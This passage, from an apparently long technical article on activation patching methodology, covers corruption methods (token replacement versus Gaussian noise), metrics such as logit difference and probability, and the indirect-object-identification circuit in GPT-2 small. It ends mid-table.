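# Best practices and reporting standards for activation patching experiments

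## What an activation patching experiment measures

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network contribute to a particular behaviour. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal value (an activation) from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained models, and most of its users study language models. In a 2020 study of gender bias, Jesse Vig and colleagues brought it to language models from causal mediation analysis, a method for tracing how a cause acts through intermediate variables. Papers also call it causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation, though these names sometimes refer to only one variant.

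The models discussed here are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, its token embedding. Each token position then has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer of the model adds something to it. Attention heads move information between positions. A head at one position gives more or less weight to earlier positions ("attends" to them) and writes the information it gathers into the residual stream. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the most probable next token. All the intermediate vectors are activations, and an experimenter can overwrite any of them.

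### Three runs and a score

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure with two prompts about landmarks. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should continue with "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", where the right continuation is "Rome". The experiment takes three runs:

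1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and the experimenter stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt and the experimenter records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter replaces one activation with its stored counterpart from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

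If the patched run now favours "Paris", the copied activation was enough, in this setting, to carry the difference between the two landmarks. (Copying from the corrupted run into the clean one answers a different question.) If the output stays at "Rome", the result is harder to interpret. The relevant information may sit elsewhere, or the model may need two components together, in which case restoring either one alone changes nothing. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, overlooks the second possibility when it takes an unchanged output to mean that the information sits elsewhere.

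Patching between two prompts only detects what differs between them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the activations for the Colosseum prompt hold many facts at once, including that the text is English, the subject is the Colosseum, and the sentence is about a location. Overwriting an activation with zeros disturbs whichever of these facts it holds. Patching from a prompt about another landmark changes only the landmark, because the prompts share the other facts. Patching from an Italian translation of the same sentence would instead locate where the model represents the language. The landmark experiment therefore cannot show how the model recognises that it should name a city.

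To compare patches, the experimenter has to reduce thousands of logits to one number. A common choice is the logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda then divide the change that the patch causes by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

normalised patching effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A score of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, and copying in one MLP output raises it from −2 to 1. The patch has recovered 3 of the 6 units between the runs, so its score is 0.5. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1. A patch that lowered the logit difference to −3 would score about −0.17, and one that raised it to 4.6 would score 1.1.

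Not everyone normalises the effect. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical score as the unnormalised change in the metric, which is 3 in the example above. A reader who sees an effect of "0.5" therefore has to check whether it means half of the gap or half a logit.

### The IOI task and its circuit

Much of the evidence on how to patch comes from one task in one small model. In the task, indirect object identification (IOI), the model must complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bag to" with "Mary". The model is GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the indirect object ("Mary")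 to the subject ("John") 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task and reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. This figure is presumably lower because the correct name has to beat every other token, not just the other name.

A model can solve the task by finding the names in the sentence, dropping any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 attention heads carry out something close to this procedure. They called the set a circuit, meaning a subset of the model's components that is responsible for a behaviour. The usual notation gives the layer and then the head, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

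| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal a repeat |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the token after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first "John", and so signal the repeat by another route |
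| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At the last token, lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | A mixed group whose influence on the output grows when the name movers are out of action |

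The remaining three of the 26 heads have less distinct attention patterns. Head 0.10 resembles the duplicate token heads, and heads 5.8 and 5.9 resemble the induction heads.

Two of these classes complicate patching. The negative name movers work against the correct answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that they help the model hedge, avoiding large penalties when it is wrong. The backup name movers hide the importance of other heads. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

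Zhang and Nanda, for example, measured the normalised score for the S-inhibition heads on IOI sentences. They corrupted the sentences by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", and restoring the heads' clean values then gave a score of 1.04, a full recovery with a slight overshoot. The same restoration gave only 0.49 when they corrupted the sentences with random noise instead of a different name.

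### Reading a map of effects

Each patched run tests one activation, so in practice the experimenter repeats the run for every activation of a given kind, such as every attention head or the MLP output at every layer and token position. The experimenter then plots the effects as a grid or heat map.

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* runs such a sweep on the IOI task. In the clean prompt John gives the bag, so the answer is "Mary", and in the corrupted prompt Mary gives it, so the answer is "John". For each layer and position, Nanda copies the clean residual stream into the corrupted run and records the logit difference. In the early layers, the large effects are all at the second subject token, the only word that differs between the prompts. Around layers 7 and 8 they move to the final token and stay there.

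Much of this map was certain before the sweep. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the second subject token. After the last layer, the model's answer is computed from the final position. Tokens before the second subject token cannot show an effect, since each position in this type of model depends only on itself and earlier positions. Nanda learned from the sweep that the information moves from the second subject token to the final position within about two layers, without passing through the tokens between them. This is consistent with the circuit described by Wang and colleagues, in which all four S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8.

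The map shows where the information about the second subject is, but not what the model does with it. Nanda points out that the map would look the same if the heads in layers 7 and 8 simply moved the name "John" to the final token and the model detected the duplicate only there. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues describe, heads detect the duplicate earlier, at the second subject token. Distinguishing these accounts required further experiments on individual heads, because a sweep over the residual stream would give the same result for both.

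Finer sweeps also need more runs. Patching each head of GPT-2 small takes 144 patched runs per pair of prompts, and patching each head at each position of a 15-token prompt takes 2,160. Nanda's post proposes attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate every effect from two forward passes and one backward pass. He recommends it for generating hypotheses, and reports that the estimates are decent for small activations such as head outputs and bad for large ones such as the residual stream.

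### Searching for a circuit and testing one

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two uses of patching. In exploratory patching, the experimenter searches for the components involved in a behaviour by patching them one at a time, usually in a sweep, and ends up with candidates and a hypothesis. In confirmatory patching, the experimenter starts with a hypothesised circuit and tests whether it includes everything the task needs. To do this, they patch many components at once, typically everything outside the circuit, and check whether the behaviour survives.

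An exploratory sweep can miss much of a circuit. Zhang and Nanda patched each attention head of GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI) prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. Every head they detected belonged to the published circuit. But when they swapped the name at the second subject position and scored by logit difference, they detected only one of the three name movers and neither of the two main duplicate token heads. They concluded that finding the full circuit had also required extensive manual inspection and path patching, a narrower variant in which the patch reaches only selected later components.

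In a confirmatory test of their own circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activations outside it with averages taken over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. This percentage is a measure of what researchers call faithfulness.

A figure like that is less persuasive than it seems, because a circuit can pass one confirmatory test and still omit components that the model uses. In the same paper, Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller, naive circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, so it looked better on faithfulness alone than their more complete 26-head circuit. Its gaps showed up only when they removed further groups of heads from both the naive circuit and the full model, and the full model's performance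 held up much better. The 26-head circuit held up when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but a search for the most damaging sets found some whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 logits apart.

### Where the recommendations come from

The advice on activation patching is spread over several documents that rest on different kinds of evidence. Zhang and Nanda (ICLR 2024) tested whether results on published tasks (IOI, factual recall, Python docstrings, arithmetic and others) changed when they varied the corruption method or the metric. Their models had at most 6 billion parameters, and they only patched clean activations into corrupted runs. Heimersheim and Nanda say their guide draws on their own experience with the technique, and they argue mostly from worked examples. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders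 (2024) tested other researchers' published circuits in different ways. They also compared the methods of seven earlier works and found that no two matched in every respect.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose that papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. (Their summary of the IOI work mentions ten patched heads, but the original circuit has 26.) Lan and colleagues (2026) propose a standing system for reviewing papers after publication.

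| Document | Basis | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Nanda | Comparative experiments | Corrupt prompts by swapping tokens where possible; prefer logit difference to probability; try corrupting different tokens; patch single layers before groups of layers |
| Heimersheim and Nanda | The authors' experience | Usually patch rather than ablate; test a range of corrupted prompts; keep the two patching directions apart; use several metrics; start coarse and refine |
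| Miller and colleagues | Tests of published circuits | Describe the procedure precisely; match the test to the way the circuit is specified; evaluate the average case and the worst case |
| Lin and Liu | Audits of 10 and 30 papers | Say whether the claim is causal; name the identification strategy; list the assumptions and test at least one; say what follows if they fail |
| Lan and colleagues | Position paper | Use several prompt distributions and track how results vary; build shared guidelines through continuous review |

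No single document contains the whole list. Zhang and Nanda give no tested advice on patching in the other direction, and the advice to look at the worst case comes from Miller and colleagues. Later authors tend to cite the two guides together, as *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) does when it warns that results depend on prompts, granularity and metrics.

The two guides are not independent. Neel Nanda is an author of both, and of the post on attribution patching, so their shared preference for logit difference is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be. Miller and colleagues, by contrast, decline to name one correct method because, they argue, the choice of ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to perform.

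## Choosing the corrupted prompt

Researchers make corrupted prompts in two main ways. Symmetric token replacement (STR) swaps the key tokens for similar ones, as in the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum pair. Gaussian noising (GN) leaves the text unchanged and adds random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens. Zhang and Nanda found that the two methods can identify different components of the same model, and they recommend STR wherever possible. With STR, the choice of which tokens to swap, and what to replace them with, affects which components the experiment can find.

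### How STR and GN work

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced GN in a 2022 study of where GPT models store facts. The experimenter takes the embedding of each token in the subject (for example "The Eiffel Tower") and adds a random number to every coordinate. Zhang and Nanda follow the original recipe and draw these numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a scale of three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings. Weaker noise may not work. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that at a level only slightly below the original one, the model can recover the correct answer despite the noise, which leaves a patch with nothing to restore. (GN is unrelated to the "noising" direction of patching, in which corrupted activations go into a clean run.)

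STR needs a second prompt that is as ordinary as the first and has the same number of tokens. The lengths must match because a patch copies an activation into the same position in the other run. If "The Colosseum" took one token more than "The Eiffel Tower", every later token would be off by one position. The second prompt also supplies a natural wrong answer, "Rome", for the logit difference. Adding noise to "The Eiffel Tower" leaves a prompt with no correct city, so Zhang and Nanda scored their GN runs with the wrong answer from the matching STR prompt.

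GN is convenient because it works on a single prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that it had not seen much recent use, but several 2026 papers rely on it, in different ways. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, scale the noise to three times the standard deviation of the whole embedding matrix. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also uses a factor of three, but computes the standard deviation from the embeddings of subject tokens only, separately for each model. A paper that reports "Gaussian noise at three standard deviations" therefore also needs to specify which embeddings were used to compute the standard deviation.

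The number of random draws also varies. Lu and colleagues used one draw per fact, which they list as a limitation. They also filtered the facts, requiring among other things that the noise shift the logit difference far enough. For Mixtral, one of their two models, 256 of the first 581 facts passed. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) adds noise to long passages and averages over 10 draws. In some of its conditions, the noise still had almost no effect on the answer. The normalised score divides by that effect, so it becomes unstable when the effect is close to zero, and the researchers capped extreme scores at the 5th and 95th percentiles.

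### Factual recall and IOI under both methods

Meng and colleagues had used GN to argue that GPT models recall facts in their early-to-middle MLP layers while processing the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment in GPT-2 XL with both kinds of corruption. They assembled 145 pairs of prompts of equal token length, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball) and "Don Shula professionally plays the sport of" (football). They used each prompt once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one, and restored the MLP outputs at the last subject token, several adjacent layers at a time.

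Under GN the effects peaked clearly around layer 16. Under STR the peak was barely noticeable, and the GN peak was 2 to 5 times as high, depending on how many layers were restored together. The gap appeared with either probability or logit difference as the metric, and GPT-2 large showed the same pattern. A researcher who had run only STR would have had much less reason to single out the middle layers.

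GN does not always concentrate the effects more sharply than STR. Zhang and Nanda also tested simple arithmetic in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and found that STR gave sharper concentration for addition and subtraction, by a factor of up to 4. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. Zhang and Nanda describe the sensitivity to the corruption method as "rather unpredictable", and they do not claim that the GN peak is illusory.

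For IOI, they used 500 sentences. In the John and Mary example, the first and second "John" are usually labeled S1 and S2, and "Mary" is labeled IO. The STR version replaced S2 with the IO, so that Mary gives the bag and the right answer becomes "John". The GN version added noise to the embedding of S2. They patched every attention head and used the detection threshold of two standard deviations described earlier.

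| Corruption of S2 | Metric | Heads detected as helpful | Heads detected as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| STR | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| GN | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| STR | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| GN | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

The disagreement is smaller than the paper's summary suggests if one scores by logit difference, as Zhang and Nanda recommend. The only difference is then head 3.0, a duplicate token head in the published circuit, which only GN detected. The lists differ more when scored by probability, where GN misses heads 8.10 and 9.9 and marks 0.10 as harmful, although Wang and colleagues found that it helps.

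GN did worse on two other tasks. In one, GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45, and STR changes the starting year to 1701. With STR and logit difference, Zhang and Nanda detected five heads, four of which earlier studies had also found. With GN they detected eight heads, only three of which STR had also detected, and the plots showed no clear localisation. GN also gave noisier results in a 4-layer model that completes Python docstrings, though both methods picked out 3.0 and 3.6, the two heads that an earlier study had found to move the answer to the final position.

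### Does noise put the model out of distribution?

Zhang and Nanda suspect that GN interferes with the model's normal processing because it produces embeddings that did not occur in training. Their evidence comes from the IOI experiment, where head 0.10 attends from S2 to S1 on clean prompts and signals that the name is repeated. Under GN, this attention largely disappears. The head is in the first layer, so it reads the noised embedding directly, which may be why the head appears harmful under GN.

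Corruption also changes where the name movers attend. On clean prompts they put 0.58 of their attention on the IO. Under STR the pattern is the same with the two names exchanged. Under GN they split their attention, with 0.26 on the IO and 0.21 on S1. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers, almost repairs the attention pattern under STR but not under GN. This fits the earlier recovery scores of 1.04 for STR and 0.49 for GN.

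Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and the attention figures have another possible explanation. Noise on S2 removes the information about which name occurs twice, so even a model that was working perfectly would have no basis for favoring "Mary" over "John" and might well divide its attention between them. Zhang and Nanda compared the attention under GN only with the attention under a swap that reverses the answer. Replacing S2 with a third name would give a fairer comparison, because it removes the same information as the noise but leaves an ordinary sentence. The failed restoration is harder to explain this way, since the restored S-inhibition heads should have given the name movers the information about which name to avoid.

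The gap in factual recall may have a second cause. Honus Wagner and Don Shula are both sports figures, and an STR pair leaves intact whatever the model represents about both, whereas GN damages all information about the subject. If the middle MLP layers supply some of the shared information, they would matter more under GN even if the noise did not make the model behave abnormally.

### Tests on newer models

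Direct comparisons of noise and token replacement on newer models seem to be rare. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) made one in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, using Gaperon-8B, a model that switches from English to French when its prompt contains a planted nine-token Latin phrase. They removed the phrase by replacing its token embeddings, either with Gaussian noise of one standard deviation or with the embeddings of common English words such as "the" and "of". The noise recipe again differs from the original.

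Kulumba and colleagues ran 30 prompts with 5 random seeds each. When they restored the residual stream at the last position in layer 7, 15 or 31, recovery under noise and under common words agreed to within about 3 percentage points. But at layer 3, recovery was 1% under noise and 47% under common words. They explain that the noise damages the trigger positions so badly that later heads, which still read from those positions, cannot use the restored activation. In 6 of 10 test cases the noise also made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags instead of English.

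This supports the concern about GN, at least for early layers. The paper warns that noise inflates recovery estimates, but in its own layer 3 result, noise gave the much lower estimate. The comparison is also not quite a test of STR, because a random string of common words is not a natural counterpart to the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues recommend that future studies check their corruption against an alternative, which seems the safest lesson from the paper.

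Similar checks outside text have mostly found that the type of corruption changes the details but not the broad conclusion. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compares four ways of corrupting the input of protein language models, including masking amino acids and replacing them with biologically similar ones. All four led to the same core mechanism for detecting repeated sequences. For approximate repeats, replacement with similar amino acids, the method closest to STR, gave the smallest circuits, and these were largely contained in the circuits from the other methods. *Where To Look?* (2026) corrupts the images given to vision-language models with either diffusion noise or blur. The correlation between causal importance and spatial position stayed weak for most models under both, but for LLaVA-NeXT it changed sign, from 0.042 to −0.022.

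### What each contrast traces

Patching only detects what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt determines which question the experiment answers. To find the part of the model that chooses which fact about the Colosseum to recall, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using the Colosseum in both prompts but asking for its city in one and its country in the other.

They list several corruptions of an IOI sentence in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives away a bottle of milk. The table below gives only the names, in order.

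| Sentence | What differs from the clean sentence | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, John (clean) | | |
| Alice, Bob, Alice | The names, with the same arrangement | Where the model represents the names |
| John, Mary, Mary | Who gives and who receives | The name and position of the indirect object |
| Mary, John, Mary | The two names trade places throughout | The name of the indirect object, but not its position |
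| John, Mary, Alice | No name occurs twice | Features specific to IOI, such as the repetition |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the names, and none occurs twice | All relevant components |

The two corruptions that use only "John" and "Mary" both change the correct answer from "Mary" to "John", but "John, Mary, Mary" also moves the answer from the second name in the sentence to the first. A head that only encodes "the answer is the second name" would therefore have different outputs in the clean and corrupted runs, and patching it could have an effect. With "Mary, John, Mary", the answer is still the second name, so the head would have the same output in both runs and the experimenter would not detect it. Running both corruptions helps separate heads that track positions from heads that track names.

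Papers on the IOI circuit use different contrasts. Zhang and Nanda's main experiment uses "John, Mary, Mary". *Circuit Condensation* (2026) replaces S2 with a third name, as in "John, Mary, Alice". *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses Wang and colleagues' version, which has three unrelated names. Some differences between their circuits could come from the prompts alone, so any comparison has to account for the contrasts.

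### Corrupting S1 and IO instead of S2

Zhang and Nanda tested this by changing which tokens they corrupted. When they corrupted S2, they missed at least two of the three name movers with every combination of corruption method and metric, even though these heads write the answer into the output. They then left S2 unchanged and replaced S1 and the IO with two unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave a bag to". Using STR and logit difference, they detected all three name movers, both negative name movers, and no other heads. Corrupting the same two tokens with GN identified the same heads.

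The published circuit suggests why. When S2 changes from "John" to "Mary", both names are still in the sentence and only their roles change, so patching picks out the heads that track the roles. When S1 and the IO change, "Mary" is no longer in the sentence. Restoring an S-inhibition head may redirect the name movers' attention, but they can only copy names in the sentence. Restoring the output of a name mover puts "Mary" back directly.

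With STR and logit difference, the two sweeps together detect nine of the 26 heads in the circuit, compared with seven for the S2 sweep alone. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying different tokens whenever a prompt has more than one that matters. The second sweep takes little extra compute on a model like GPT-2 small.

### Narrow contrasts for exploring, wide ones for confirming

For exploratory patching, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes between the prompts, because these help narrow down what each component tracks. They give the example of a toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Replacing both words with random ones shows which components matter. Replacing only "Nobel", and then only "Peace", shows which component depends on which word.

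For confirmatory patching, they recommend the opposite, a wide set of prompts that varies everything the hypothesised circuit is supposed to handle. Confirmatory patching overwrites everything outside the circuit, and a narrow contrast would make the test too easy to pass. For example, if the answer is always in the same position in the clean and corrupted prompts, components that track its position have similar activations in both. Overwriting them changes little, so a circuit that wrongly omits them still passes.

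A narrow contrast can require more than one edit. *Circuit Condensation* also studies subject-verb agreement, where sentences often contain an "attractor", a second noun that differs in number from the subject. Changing only the subject's number would change both the correct verb and whether the two nouns differ in number. The researchers therefore change the number of both nouns, which changes the correct verb but keeps the mismatch.

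Contrasts can also be too wide to be useful. *CircuitSteer* (2026) looks for circuits in Gemma-2-2B by comparing how often internal features are active on two sets of prompts. It relies on a contrast as activation patching does, though it is a different method. The researchers kept the target prompts fixed and varied the comparison set. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the target prompts were multiple-choice questions. When the comparison set was ordinary web or encyclopedia text, the search failed completely because the method could not separate sycophancy from the multiple-choice format. On a second task, RTP, unrelated web text led to almost entirely different circuit connections (an overlap of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1), but steering the model with the results still had a similar effect.

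### When no matching prompt exists

STR requires prompts of equal token length, which limits what researchers can study with it. Zhang and Nanda used only IOI sentences with single-token names, and they kept the numbers in their addition and subtraction prompts at 250 or below because the tokenizer splits larger ones. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), which patches prompts with several worked examples, keeps the number of tokens the same in every example's input and output. Findings from such datasets may not carry over to longer names or numbers, because the model has to combine several tokens to represent them.

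Some researchers exclude corrupted prompts that differ in length from the original. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, study how five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters handle damaged prompts. They damage the prompts in four ways: deleting words, replacing words with function words such as "the", scrambling the letters inside words, and inserting irrelevant sentences. Deletion and insertion change the number of tokens, so the patching experiments cover only replacement and scrambled spelling, and they exclude any pair whose lengths still differ. The patching results therefore don't cover deletion, which was one of the two most damaging corruptions. The length filter may also bias the remaining sample. Function words are usually one token long, so a replacement pair is most likely to pass the filter if the original words were also single tokens, which favours short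 and common words. Garg and Beck disclose the filter, and a count of the excluded pairs would let readers judge how much it matters.

Padding is another way to make the two texts the same length. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes patching between a prompt and the model's own response to it, with padding tokens added to the prompt. Padding lets researchers copy activations position by position, but words at the same position may not have the same role in the two texts.

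A related problem arises when an experimenter averages over many prompts and the same role falls at different positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, solve it by labelling spans of tokens. In sentences about how long something lasted, for example, "war" and "Black Plague" are both labelled as the subject. The method adds up the effects within each span before averaging over prompts. At equal faithfulness, the resulting circuits were smaller than circuits that ignored position. The two prompts in a pair must still have equal lengths, because the method subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's at matching positions.

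Other inputs have no obvious counterpart. For images, *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) replaces noise with pairs of pictures that differ in one concept, and uses STR for the accompanying text. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) write in *CircuitKIT* that circuit discovery has been largely confined to standard tasks like IOI because good pairs are hard to construct in practice. Their software uses templates to generate corrupted prompts from a user's own examples. If no counterpart exists, it uses methods that need only clean prompts, such as training a mask that keeps as few components as possible while preserving performance. Without a corrupted prompt, though, the user can't choose which property to vary and which to hold fixed.

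Zhang and Nanda accept GN as an alternative when the tokens cannot line up or have no natural substitute. Because the recipes differ so much, a paper that uses GN should state the scale of the noise, how it calculated that scale, whether it added the noise to the embeddings or replaced them, and how many draws it averaged. Reporting the model's output in the corrupted run would also show whether the noise removed the answer or broke the model.

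## Choosing the metric, and why to report several

A patched run produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the metric reduces these logits to one number. Zhang and Nanda found that changing only the metric can change which token positions and attention heads look important. They recommend logit difference and generally advise against probability. Heimersheim and Nanda also trust logit difference most, but they suggest computing several metrics for every experiment because each one misses something.

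### Definitions

Write z(t) for the logit of token t, r for the right answer and w for the chosen wrong answer. The model converts logits into probabilities with the softmax function, where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary:

P(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(u))

| Metric | Formula | Continuous? | Roughly linear in the logits? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | z(r) | Yes | Yes | Whether the other logits moved by the same amount |
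| Logit difference | z(r) − z(w) | Yes | Yes | Whether r rose or w fell, and whether either answer is likely |
| Log-probability | log P(r) = z(r) − log Σ exp(z(u)) | Yes | Only while P(r) is well below 1 | Further gains once P(r) is near 1, and whether w rose along with r |
| Probability | P(r) | Yes | No | Most changes when P(r) is near 0 or 1, and whether w rose along with r |
| KL divergence | Σ P_clean(t) × log(P_clean(t) / P(t)) | Yes | No | Which tokens account for the change |
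| Accuracy | 1 if r has the highest logit, otherwise 0 | No | No | Anything that leaves r on the same side of first place |
| Rank | Number of tokens with a higher logit than r | No | No | Anything that does not move r past another token |

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares a run's whole output distribution with the clean run's. It is 0 when the two are identical, so a successful patch lowers it. Zhang and Nanda therefore score a patch by the divergence in the corrupted run minus the divergence in the patched run.

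Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a single logit has no natural zero point. Heimersheim and Nanda call the raw logit a somewhat unprincipled metric that tends to work in practice, and they suggest shifting the logits so that their mean is zero. The logit difference between two tokens avoids this problem because a shared shift cancels out, and it equals the difference between their log-probabilities.

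### How probability distorts effects

The main argument for logit difference is that each component of a transformer adds a vector to the residual stream, and the logits are a nearly linear function of the total (a normalisation step before the output keeps it from being exactly linear). Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name. On IOI prompts, it raises the logit difference by 1 whatever the other components do, but its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on how likely "Mary" already was.

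The size of this distortion follows from the softmax formula. Adding 2 to a token's logit adds 2 to its log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). This raises a probability of 50% to 88%, a gain of 38 percentage points, but the same increase in the logit raises a probability of 0.25% only to 1.8%, a gain of less than 2 points.

Probability also exaggerates the differences between components when the right answer starts out unlikely. If the answer's probability starts at 0.25%, a patch that adds 2 to its logit raises the probability to about 1.8%, while a patch that adds 4 raises it to about 12%. The second patch has twice the effect on the logit but about 7.5 times the effect on the probability.

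Heimersheim and Nanda show how the choice of metric can affect conclusions, using GPT-2 medium and an Eiffel Tower prompt. Around layer 17, a modest increase in logit difference produces a jump in probability. The log-probability levels off after that layer. The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15, where its logit exceeds those of the last few competing tokens. A researcher would therefore conclude that layer 15 was decisive from a plot of rank alone, but would pick layer 17 from a plot of probability alone.

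Zhang and Nanda found a similar discrepancy across token positions. In an extension of their factual recall experiment, they patched the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL five adjacent layers at a time, at every position instead of only the last subject token. They divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
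|---|---|---|
| STR (swapped subject) | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| GN (noise on the subject) | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Probability makes the last subject token look far more important than the tokens before it, while logit difference makes it look only slightly more important, or less important under GN. The same tendency appeared with other window sizes and in GPT-J. This pattern is consistent with probability inflating larger effects, but Zhang and Nanda did not test that explanation and had no independent measure of each position's importance.

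Dividing by a small probability exaggerates a patch's effect. An earlier study of arithmetic by Alessandro Stolfo and colleagues used a metric that includes the relative change, (P patched − P corrupted) / P corrupted. When Zhang and Nanda used this metric with STR, they found an extremely pronounced peak, which they attributed to the tiny probability of the right answer in the corrupted run. A rise from 0.1% to 2% is a relative change of 19, while a rise from 40% to 60% is 0.5.

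### The probability floor and head 11.10

Probability is an especially poor metric for finding components that make the right answer less likely. The IOI circuit has two, the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" with STR, they found both heads using either logit difference or KL divergence, but missed 11.10 using probability.

In the corrupted run, the average probability of "Mary" was already only 0.03, and because a probability cannot be negative, no patch could lower it by more than that. The detection threshold was two standard deviations below the mean effect, or −0.027, so a head counted as harmful only if restoring it lowered the probability to about 0.003. Restoring head 11.10 lowered the probability by 0.022, or roughly three quarters, which did not reach the threshold. Head 10.7 did reach it, so detecting a harmful head was barely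 possible.

Under GN, the corrupted run left "Mary" with a probability of 0.13. This gave the negative heads more room to lower it, and the probability metric detected both of them. When Zhang and Nanda used a stronger corruption, replacing all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" dropped to 0.0005. The probability metric then detected neither head, while logit difference could still detect negative name movers.

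A paper that uses probability as its metric and reports finding no negative components should also give the probability of the correct answer in the corrupted run. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether the sweep could have detected such components.

### When logit difference misleads

Logit difference is useful because it cancels out any effect that is equal on both answers' logits. Zhang and Nanda imagine a head that raises the logits of all names. It makes "Mary" more likely but does not help the model choose between "Mary" and "John", so it does not belong in the IOI circuit. Probability may still detect such a head.

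The same property means that the logit difference doesn't show whether the model is likely to output either answer. If "Mary" has a probability of 95% and "John" 4.75%, the logit difference is about 3. It is also about 3 if "Mary" has 0.02% and "John" 0.001%, when the model is almost certain to output something else. *Beyond Patching* (2026) reports the difference in probability, P(r) − P(w), alongside the logit difference, partly because prompts can differ in how much total probability they give the candidate answers. The probability difference is about 0.90 in the first case and 0.0002 in the second.

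A more serious problem is false recovery, where the score rises even though the patch has restored nothing. Suppose the logit difference is +3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. A patch that damages the model so that it no longer prefers either name moves the difference to 0. The normalised score is then (0 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 0.5, or 50% recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda find this particularly worrying because a corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability, and indiscriminate damage tends to lower that probability most.

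Their remedy is to look at the two answers separately. In the made-up example below, two patches have the same score but do different things.

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
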